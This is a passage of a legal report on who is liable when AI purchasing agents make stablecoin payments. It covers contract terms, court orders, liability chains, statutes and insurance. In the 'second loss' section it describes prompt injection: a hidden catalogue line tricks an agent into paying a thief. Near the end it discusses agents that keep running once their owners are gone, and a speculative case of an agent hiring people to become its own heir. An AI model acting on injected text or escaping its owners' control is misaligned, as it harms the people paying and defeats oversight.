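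Legal scholars have proposed two other approaches, which Gilbert + Tobin compare. Lauren Scholz would treat the program as a "constructive agent", which has no legal personality but is subject to much of the law that governs human agents. The supplier would then probably be responsible for what its program's log shows. The parts maker would benefit too, because a human agent who exceeds a spending limit binds the employer only if the employer led the other side to believe the agent had authority to do so. But an employer who sends out a buyer with no visible limit may have given that impression.

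The other approach, Oliver's, treats deploying an agent as an open offer to contract on whatever terms the agent proposes. Courts would not have to work out what a program believed, which Oliver expects to be difficult and expensive. But on a strict reading, the parts maker would have offered to pay 200,000 dollars by switching the agent on. That seems a poor account of what the firm conveyed, at least to a supplier who knew the usual price.

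UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on state of mind and left it out. One suggestion was to infer what a party intended or knew from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it deployed it. UNCITRAL's guide leaves the choice of factors to judges. Article 8 partly avoids the problem, since it is enough that the supplier should have known of the mistake. For learning systems, this is a better test than the programmer's foresight. However, Gilbert + Tobin object that "reasonable" is a vague standard for software whose users should expect surprises.

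### When the code is the contract

The Law Commission, which advises the British government on the law of England and Wales, gave advice in 2021 on legal contracts whose terms are in ordinary language, in code or partly in each. In the customs order, the agents would probably agree by message on 10,000 records, a price and a deadline, and an escrow contract would only hold and release the money. The messages could instead describe the work and leave the deadline and the refund to the code. When two programs swap one stablecoin for another through a swap contract, the code may be the only statement of the terms.

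UNCITRAL's guide also notes that code often only performs a contract whose terms are elsewhere. This matters when the code and the written terms conflict. Suppose that under the messages, the parts maker must pay unless it objects within seven days, but the escrow code refunds it if nobody has approved the file by then. The parts maker forgets to check a good file and gets its 2,000 dollars back. If the code only performs the contract, the refund is an error and the parts maker still owes the money, but if the code is the contract, the parties agreed to the refund.

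The parties can avoid that dispute with one sentence saying whether the code or the written terms prevail. The DAO's terms gave priority to the code, which made it harder for its investors to call the 2016 withdrawals a theft. For most purchases it is safer to give priority to the written terms, because a firm's managers can read them.

Article 6 of the Model Law prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because its terms are in code. It also protects terms that depend on changing data, such as a price from an oracle, but it gives no method for interpreting code. The Law Commission proposed asking what the code would mean to a reasonable person who understands programming. That person's reading can differ from what the code does. For example, if a contract counts time in milliseconds and sets a deadline of 604,800, the code allows about ten minutes. A programmer would recognise 604,800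 as the number of seconds in a week, and might conclude that the parties meant seven days.

The Law Commission concluded that existing law could deal with smart legal contracts without a new statute. Parliament later legislated on the narrower question of what can be property. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that something can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a right that can be enforced in court, as a debt can. This supports earlier English rulings that tokens can be property, and gives a firmer legal basis for asking a court to freeze or return them.

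### What a court can order

No court can make the validators of a public ledger delete a final payment. It can give orders to people, and several of those orders have nearly the same effect. If the parts maker had paid the 200,000 dollars, it could ask for:

- **A judgment for money.** The supplier owes 198,000 dollars if the court finds that 2,000 was a fair price for the file. It can pay from any account, and the ledger doesn't matter.
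- **A payment back.** The Law Commission's answer to irreversible ledgers was that a court can order a second transaction that undoes the effect of the first. The ledger then shows both.
- **A freeze.** Circle can block USDC at a particular address, and an exchange can block a customer's account. English courts have granted freezing orders against thieves whose names nobody knew.
- **Use of a key.** A court can order whoever controls a contract's upgrade key to use it. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered the company behind Oasis, a service for managing crypto loans, to help recover assets linked to a large theft, and the company did so by using its control over the service's contracts.

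Courts don't always order the return of tokens, even when somebody took them wrongly. The trial judge in Quoine refused to order the exchange to return the bitcoin because its price had risen so steeply that the order would have been unduly harsh, so B2C2 could recover only damages. Stablecoins largely avoid this problem, since 2,000 USDC should still be worth about 2,000 dollars at the time of judgment.

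The first two orders work only if the court can find and reach the supplier. An anonymous supplier with no exchange account might ignore both. If the tokens are in a contract that nobody can change, no order can release them before the code allows it.

### Draft terms for business contracts

Firms don't have to wait for legislation, because they can put similar rules into their own contracts. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, is drafting model terms with UNCITRAL that firms could use. The latest published version, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is an unapproved working draft by the project's two reporters, dated 28 May 2026. According to an observer's report, ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), UNCITRAL told its secretariat in July to cooperate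 with the institute and other experts on such terms. The wording may therefore change.

Two firms that trade regularly, such as the parts maker and its foundry, can put the terms in a framework agreement. An online marketplace can put them in its rules. The unknown customs supplier is a harder case, because if the two agents adopted the terms themselves just before the order, the terms would rest on a contract that no person had read. The firms would again have to rely on Article 5 and the UETA. They could avoid this by using a marketplace whose rules both had accepted beforehand.

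**Eligible systems.** The parties first agree on which software may act for them. They can list particular systems, set technical specifications, set functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. A list is the strictest option, but a supplier that replaces its model every month would have to amend it every month. The draft offers three consequences for using a system that doesn't qualify:

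- the terms don't cover its actions, and ordinary law applies;
- using it is a breach of contract;
- the user is responsible for whatever the system does and compensates the other side for losses, and the parties can add that this user may not plead an unexpected outcome.

The reporters found no agreed meaning for "unexpected outcomes", so they offer three definitions. Suppose the contract allows orders of up to $10,000, but the parts maker has limited its own agent to $2,000.

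| An outcome is unexpected if it | Agent agrees to 3,000 dollars | Agent agrees to 200,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Expected | Unexpected |
| is one that the parties could not reasonably expect from such a system | Probably expected | Probably unexpected |
| departs from the limits or goals that the user set in line with the contract | Probably unexpected | Unexpected |

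The third definition favors the buyer most and is the riskiest for the supplier, who can't see the agent's settings. A separate term requires each party's settings to match the contract, so the supplier could argue that a private limit of $2,000 doesn't count. The first definition is the easiest for two programs to apply, because both can check an order against the same number before they agree. That definition doesn't work if the contract states a purpose, such as buying data services, but no amount.

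**Attribution.** Each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The draft then offers four ways to treat an unexpected outcome:

- **Option A:** it doesn't bind the party whose system produced it.
- **Option B:** that party can object promptly if it could not reasonably have expected the act, and the two sides may then agree to drop the deal.
- **Option C:** it doesn't bind that party, which must promptly notify the other side that it rejects the deal. It can also choose to keep the deal, again by prompt notice.
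- **Option D:** it doesn't bind that party if it gives prompt notice, and does bind it otherwise.

Option B gives the parts maker little protection, since a supplier that stands to earn 200,000 dollars has no reason to agree. Under Option C, if the agent mistakenly ordered a year's supply of brass, the parts maker would be tempted to watch the market for a day, then keep the brass if its price rose and reject the deal if it fell. The draft doesn't define "prompt", so the parties should set a number of hours. It also doesn't state what happens under Option C if the notice never arrives, but Option D covers that case.

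Under Options A, C and D, the supplier can lose the deal even if it had no way to know about the error. Article 8 of the Model Law protects such a supplier, but the parties' agreement overrides it. A supplier that has spent 1,200 dollars on the work would want a term covering its costs, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner provide one only for the use of a system that doesn't qualify. They also warn that the terms bind only the parties. The evaluator of an escrow, for example, could still release the money after the parts maker had rejected the deal, so the contract should also require the supplier to return it.

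For regular orders, a limit that both sides' code can read, combined with Option D and a notice period of a day or two, would leave the least room for dispute. The supplier's program could refuse any order above the limit, so a deal for 200,000 dollars would fail before it led to a legal dispute.

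## Who bears the loss

Contract law can settle what the parts maker and the supplier owe each other. It helps less when the 2,000 dollars have gone to a thief or vanished from an escrow contract. The parts maker then wants its money back, and at least seven parties besides the supplier had some part in the payment. Nobody reverses a final payment on a public ledger, so the loss stays with the firm whose money moved unless that firm can make someone else pay.

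### The chain behind one order

| Party | What it controls | What its terms usually exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The principal (the parts maker) | The choice of agent, its instructions, the spending limits and the balance | Little, since it is the customer in most of these contracts |
| The agent's developer | The code around the model, the default settings and the checks before signing | Unsuitable actions, and any liability above about a year's fees |
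| The model provider | The model's training and safeguards, and when a new version replaces it | The accuracy of the model's answers |
| The wallet company | Key storage, and whether to sign | Payments made with the customer's own credentials |
| The facilitator | Whether and when to submit a signed payment | The quality and delivery of whatever the customer bought |
| The escrow contract's author | The code, and perhaps an upgrade or pause key | Everything, under a licence that supplies the code "as is" |
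| The oracle or evaluator | The report that releases the money | The accuracy of the report and any use people make of it |
| The validators | Which transactions enter the ledger, and in what order | Nothing, because they have no contract with the payer |

Suppose a parts maker pays an agent's developer 50 dollars a month, and the developer caps its liability at a year's fees. The parts maker can recover at most 600 dollars from the developer, whether the agent lost 2,000 dollars or 40,000. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion of liability in a company's standard terms, even when the customer is another business, but they are less likely to do so when both sides could have negotiated.

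*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the most detailed English guidance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published this statement in July 2026. It doesn't bind courts, but they are likely to consider it. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes along the chain, through the warranties, indemnities and liability limits that companies agree with one another.

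Those terms tend to push the risk towards the agent's user. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar result from Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts act independently. Under this theory, nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf, so whoever receives something is responsible for deciding whether to use it. If the model writes "20,000 dollars" instead of 2,000, the agent's code didn't have to turn that into a payment, and the parts maker didn't have to give the agent an account.

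This is a good way to find out who had the last chance to stop a payment. But the parts maker can't see that the developer removed a check in last week's update, and courts consider who knew of a danger as well as who had that last chance. Burgess accepts that negligent operation could shift the blame.

### Four ways to lose the money

Suppose the parts maker's agent loses its connection and pays the supplier twice. The parts maker has a good claim to recover the second payment as money paid by mistake, without having to prove that the supplier did anything wrong. If the second payment went to a stranger's address, the parts maker has the same claim but has to find the stranger. A recipient who has already spent the money in good faith may have a defence.

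The parts maker could instead claim against the agent's developer, because paying again without checking the ledger is an ordinary programming fault. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, one of the experts who advised on the UKJT's statement, summarises its view. The developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for carelessness, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for uses it could not foresee. A purchasing agent is a narrow application, but its developer has a contract with the parts maker, so the cap of 600 dollars probably applies. If the parts maker built the agent itself from free code, it has nobody to sue.

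The second loss occurs when a line hidden in a catalogue tricks the agent into sending the 2,000 dollars to a thief. The thief owes the money back but may be impossible to find. If the supplier planted the line, the parts maker can sue the supplier for deceit.

The developer's liability depends on how a court describes the event. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that the UKJT treats misuse and autonomous action differently. A developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. It could be liable for harm the AI causes by acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen the harm. A deceived agent fits both descriptions, since a thief wrote the deceptive text and the agent acted on it. Developers have known about prompt injection for years, so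 the exception for preventable misuse may matter a great deal. It would be strongest against a developer that dropped a working block, as Bankr says it did before the transfer from Grok's wallet.

The parts maker's own carelessness can also reduce what it recovers. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT's final text applies contributory negligence to AI. In its example, a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is dangerous gets lower damages. If the parts maker had left its list of approved recipients empty and a court found it 40 percent to blame, it would recover 1,200 of the 2,000 dollars.

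In the third case, somebody exploits a flaw in the escrow contract. The thief is again the obvious defendant but is probably missing. The parts maker may never have dealt with whoever wrote the code, which leaves a claim in negligence. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, which discusses the UKJT's January draft, explains that the analysis is essentially the same for economic and physical loss. Both begin with whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. When the loss is purely financial, English courts usually look for a defendant who took on responsibility towards the claimant, and many US courts bar such negligence claims between strangers. A claim against someone who only posted free code is therefore weak. A claim is stronger against a company that runs the escrow, advertises it and takes a fee, or against the holder of a pause key who ignored an alarm.

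Courts have so far been reluctant to blame exchange developers for other people's fraud. In 2023 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit that buyers of scam tokens on the exchange Uniswap had brought against the company behind it. In 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims but sent the state-law claims back to the lower court. The Uniswap contracts had worked as intended, so the case is weaker support for a developer whose own code was faulty. An auditor that missed the flaw normally owes duties only to the developer that hired it, and only for the code it agreed to review.

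The fourth loss starts with a false report, such as an evaluator's approval of a worthless customs file. The supplier has still broken its promise, because the release of the escrow doesn't prove that the work was good, unless the parties agreed to treat the evaluator's decision as final. If the evaluator was a customs broker hired by the parts maker, the parts maker also has a claim against the broker, since a professional has to use reasonable skill and care. According to Whittaker, that duty covers the use of AI, and a professional can be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or failing to check its answers. A broker who pasted the file into a chatbot and copied out the verdict would be exposed to a negligence claim, but a jury of anonymous token holders would not, because its members have no contract with the parts maker and the voting rules treat the majority's answer as correct.

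Price oracles raise a further problem of proof. Suppose a contract uses the middle value of five reports, and four companies carelessly copy the same wrong price. Each of the four can argue that its own report made no difference:

4 wrong, 1 right: the middle value is wrong

3 wrong, 2 right: the middle value is still wrong

The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, and all four companies would meet it. Mishcon de Reya describes an exception for cases where several careless parties contributed to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. It may then be enough that a party "materially contributed" to the damage, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why the exception couldn't apply to AI. The claimant would still have to show that each company owed it a duty of care.

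### The responsibility-gap argument

In each of these cases somebody is liable in principle, even if that person is missing, poor or protected by contract terms. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible at all. Applied to an agent that pays a thief, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if that person controlled it or could have foreseen it.
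2. Nobody controlled or could have foreseen this payment. The developer didn't write a rule that produced it, the model provider didn't know about the order, and the manager at the parts maker had asked for something else.
3. So nobody is responsible for it.

The first premise may be right about moral blame, but the law often makes people who are not to blame pay. A supplier that promises 10,000 correct tariff codes owes compensation if they are wrong, however carefully it chose its software. Manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even without proof of carelessness, and employers are liable for wrongs that their staff commit at work.

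Suppose a parts maker's purchasing agent sends a small supplier so many requests that the supplier's website fails for a day. If a clerk had carelessly done this, the parts maker would be liable as the employer, even if it had hired and supervised the clerk well. The UKJT concludes that this rule doesn't extend to software, because an AI isn't a legal person and can't commit a wrong. The supplier would have to show that some person set up or ran the agent carelessly. Under English law, using an agent therefore carries slightly less liability risk than using a clerk. The UKJT's final statement makes an exception for duties that a party can't hand over to others, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, but a purchasing department has few of those.

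The second premise is wrong to require foresight of the exact payment. Negligence law requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In a well-known 1963 case, workmen left paraffin lamps by an open manhole, and a boy was burned when one exploded. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A firm that gives an agent an uncapped account can likewise foresee that the agent will eventually pay the wrong amount or the wrong person. Similarly, Slaughter and May report that for negligent false statements by chatbots, the UKJT focuses more on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment than on the output.

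The US judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is careless when the precaution costs less than the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. For the agent that makes 5,000 payments of 40 dollars a month, rare slips that add three zeros to a payment cost an expected 2,000 dollars a month, or 24,000 a year. A limit in the wallet that prevents them might cost 200 dollars of somebody's time. Leaving it out is careless by Hand's test, regardless of why the model made the payment.

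This reply does not cover every loss. The same agent also sends ordinary 40-dollar payments to the wrong supplier, and a firm might have taken every sensible precaution against such errors. Nobody is then at fault, and as Slaughter and May put it, the risk "typically lies where it falls" unless a contract provides otherwise. So the gap is real for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. The loss stays with whoever had the money, which is unfair mainly when that person had no say in using the agent.

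### The statutes as of December 2026

California has legislated against part of the second premise. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Civil Code section 1714.46, as published by Public.Law, preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did.

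The statute doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the claimant still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim. It applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. That covers language models, but probably not an escrow contract that follows fixed rules.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability rules and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, and a company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

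The directive gives the parts maker almost no protection. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally, and it doesn't cover a payment to the wrong account. A private person might have a claim if a faulty wallet program deleted the only copy of their private key. They could argue that this destroyed personal data and that losing access to the tokens was a resulting loss. The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who published the wallet's code would not be liable under it.

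EU member states have to put the directive into effect through national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. The EU has also dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

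Britain has no AI liability statute, and the UKJT thinks English law mostly doesn't need one. But it identifies a gap in product liability, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably doesn't treat pure software as goods. The Law Commission plans to review the act. Businesses would gain little from extending it to software, since it protects people and private property.

### Code without an owner

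Several American cases have tested whether people can avoid liability by putting a service into smart contracts and handing control to token holders. Such a group is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), and the 2016 fund was named after the term.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued Ooki DAO over an unregistered trading service. The founders had transferred control from their company to the token holders and, according to the CFTC, believed this would put the service beyond regulators' reach. The DAO had no office or officers, so the court allowed the CFTC to serve the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. Nobody appeared to defend the case, and in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment. It found that the DAO was an association that could be sued, fined it about 643,000 dollars and ordered its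 website to close.

Private claimants have used a similar route. The same project, formerly called bZx, lost about 55 million dollars in 2021 when a thief tricked one of its developers into giving up a key. In March 2023 a federal court in California let customers pursue a negligence claim against the DAO and some of its token holders, reasoning that the token holders could be partners in a business. In November 2024 another federal court in California reached a similar conclusion about Lido DAO, which runs a service for staking ether. It let a buyer of Lido's tokens proceed against three investment firms because the complaint alleged that they had helped run the DAO. Both courts decided only that the claims could go forward.

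These rulings matter because each partner in a general partnership is liable for all of its debts. Suppose a DAO runs the escrow contract, a flaw costs its customers 10 million dollars, and the only identifiable holder has 2 percent of the tokens. If the DAO is a partnership, the customers can claim the whole 10 million from that holder, who then has to find the other partners to recover 9.8 million. For the parts maker, a known investment firm among the token holders is better protection than any promise in the DAO's documentation. Some DAOs now register under laws such as Wyoming's, which give them legal personality and shield their members from personal liability.

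The Tornado Cash cases concern code that nobody can change. Tornado Cash is a set of contracts on Ethereum that mixes people's deposits so that outsiders can't tell who withdrew whose money. The US Treasury put it on the sanctions list in 2022, after thieves used it to launder stolen funds. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not "property" under the sanctions statute, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

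That ruling didn't protect the code's developers. In 2025, a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge set the retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027, while a motion for acquittal was still pending. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group.

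Criminal charges don't compensate anybody, and the Fifth Circuit interpreted a sanctions law, so neither decides who would pay for a flaw in an escrow contract. But they suggest where a claimant could look for a defendant, because a court may find that no one owns the code and still ask who wrote it, ran its website or earned its fees. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal held it arguable that Bitcoin's developers owed a duty to help an owner who had lost access to about 111,000 bitcoin. The claim ended without a trial after another court found that Craig Wright, the man behind it, had lied about inventing Bitcoin.

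### Agents that nobody can stop

Wu thinks existing regulation can assign responsibility to a company for an agent it deploys. The unresolved case is an agent that an anonymous developer runs on decentralised infrastructure. Hu and Fangting go further and ask what happens when an agent outlives the person behind it. Their work is speculative design, which imagines a future to test ideas about it.

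Spore.fun, launched in 2024, already runs AI agents that have their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their computing and create successor agents. An agent of this type stops when its money runs out, but anyone can revive it years later by sending it more. If the owner dies or loses the keys, or if the DAO in charge stops voting, the ledger shows no change and the agent keeps running.

Suppose the customs classifier is such an agent and the student who built it has died. It still takes orders, but nobody has updated its tariff, so the codes it sells are out of date. The parts maker could claim against the student's estate, but the heirs may not have the keys or know that the agent exists. A court could order them to stop the agent, but they would have no way to do it.

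Hu and Fangting describe the worst case as "a defendant-shaped hole". This problem is practical and doesn't rescue the responsibility-gap argument. Someone who seals an agent's key in hardware and keeps no way to stop it can foresee that the agent will one day do harm nobody can halt. A court could treat the decision to give up control as the careless act, but it may not find anyone alive, identifiable and solvent to hold responsible.

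The paper tests one remedy, an invented Ethereum standard dated 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. A service would report an owner's death to the ledger, and the heir could then claim the agent. If no heir did, verified people would vote on a new owner. The paper then describes ways to abuse the standard. Criminals could buy a false death report and take a living person's agents, and a contract that transfers valuable property when a named person dies gives somebody a reason to kill that person. In the last attack, the agent hires people to pass the identity checks and becomes its own heir. Each repair adds another notary or court, which ledgers were meant to make unnecessary.

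Even when an agent is out of reach, the people it deals with can act against it. Circle can freeze its USDC, websites can remove it from their listings, and oracles can refuse to serve it. Sellers of computing power can also refuse it, although a decentralised network may have many other sellers. These measures limit further harm but don't repay the parts maker. Hu and Fangting compare abandoned agents to feral animals, whose damage nobody has to pay for. The comparison suggests that lawmakers could impose a rule while the agent still has an owner, such as a penalty for abandoning it or a deposit before releasing it.

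### Paying without finding fault

Of these remedies, only a deposit, or bond, still works after everyone responsible has disappeared. It compensates customers only if it is large enough and the contract pays it to them. If an agent has a 2,000-dollar bond and 50 open orders of 2,000 dollars each, the bond covers 2 percent of what the agent could take, and the first customer to claim may get the whole bond. Someone also has to decide whether a claim is valid, so a bond needs an evaluator, just as an escrow does.

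Insurance can cover larger sums, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to software agents. Crime policies usually cover theft by outsiders but often exclude payments the firm made voluntarily, unless it buys extra cover for deception. In January 2026 the insurance-data company Verisk introduced optional wording that lets US insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist insurers have started to sell cover for AI errors. Nexus Mutual, a member-funded pool, has covered thefts from named smart contracts since 2019.

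An insurer would have to charge for the agent's rare slips. The expected loss from them is 24,000 dollars a year, and if claims make up 65 percent of premiums, the price is

24,000 ÷ 0.65 = about 37,000 dollars a year

The firm would do better to spend 200 dollars on a limit, and a sensible insurer would refuse cover without one. Flaws in a shared contract are harder to insure because every customer loses at once. Suppose 5,000 customers each keep 2,000 dollars in the same escrow, with a 2 percent yearly chance that somebody empties it. Premiums that match the expected loss bring in 200,000 dollars a year, but the insurer may have to pay 10 million, or 50 years of premiums, in a single day. The insurer needs to cover many unrelated contracts or set a low limit on its payout for each.

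Payment companies could share losses instead. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to reimburse up to 85,000 pounds to consumers and very small businesses tricked into making certain bank transfers. The sender's and the recipient's companies each pay half, whether or not either was careless. The scheme doesn't cover stablecoin payments on public ledgers.

A wallet company and a facilitator could offer something similar. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and they split the losses equally, each would pay an average of a hundredth of a cent per 20-cent record and one dollar per 2,000-dollar order. A facilitator that charges a fraction of a cent per settlement could afford to cover the records but not the orders, so it would have to charge a percentage, as card companies do. Customers with full cover would also have less reason to set limits. Requiring them to pay the first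 part of each loss, known as an excess, would preserve some of that incentive.

All of these schemes need evidence of what happened. Gong proposes an "evidence envelope" for each agent payment, which would contain the mandate, the budget, the supplier's identity, the quote, the payment, the delivery receipt and the version of the rules in force. No common format exists yet. The envelope would show whether the agent exceeded its limits or the supplier never delivered, and the firm could keep it private until an auditor or a court needed it. Whoever keeps this record can alter it, so the parties should store its cryptographic hash on a ledger when they create it.

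A duty to keep logs needs a penalty for losing them. The EU's new directive penalizes a defendant that withholds relevant evidence by presuming that its product was defective. The parts maker can't rely on that rule, but it could write a similar one into its contracts with the agent's developer and the wallet company. If either can't produce its log of a disputed payment, it would bear the loss, without the usual cap on its liability.
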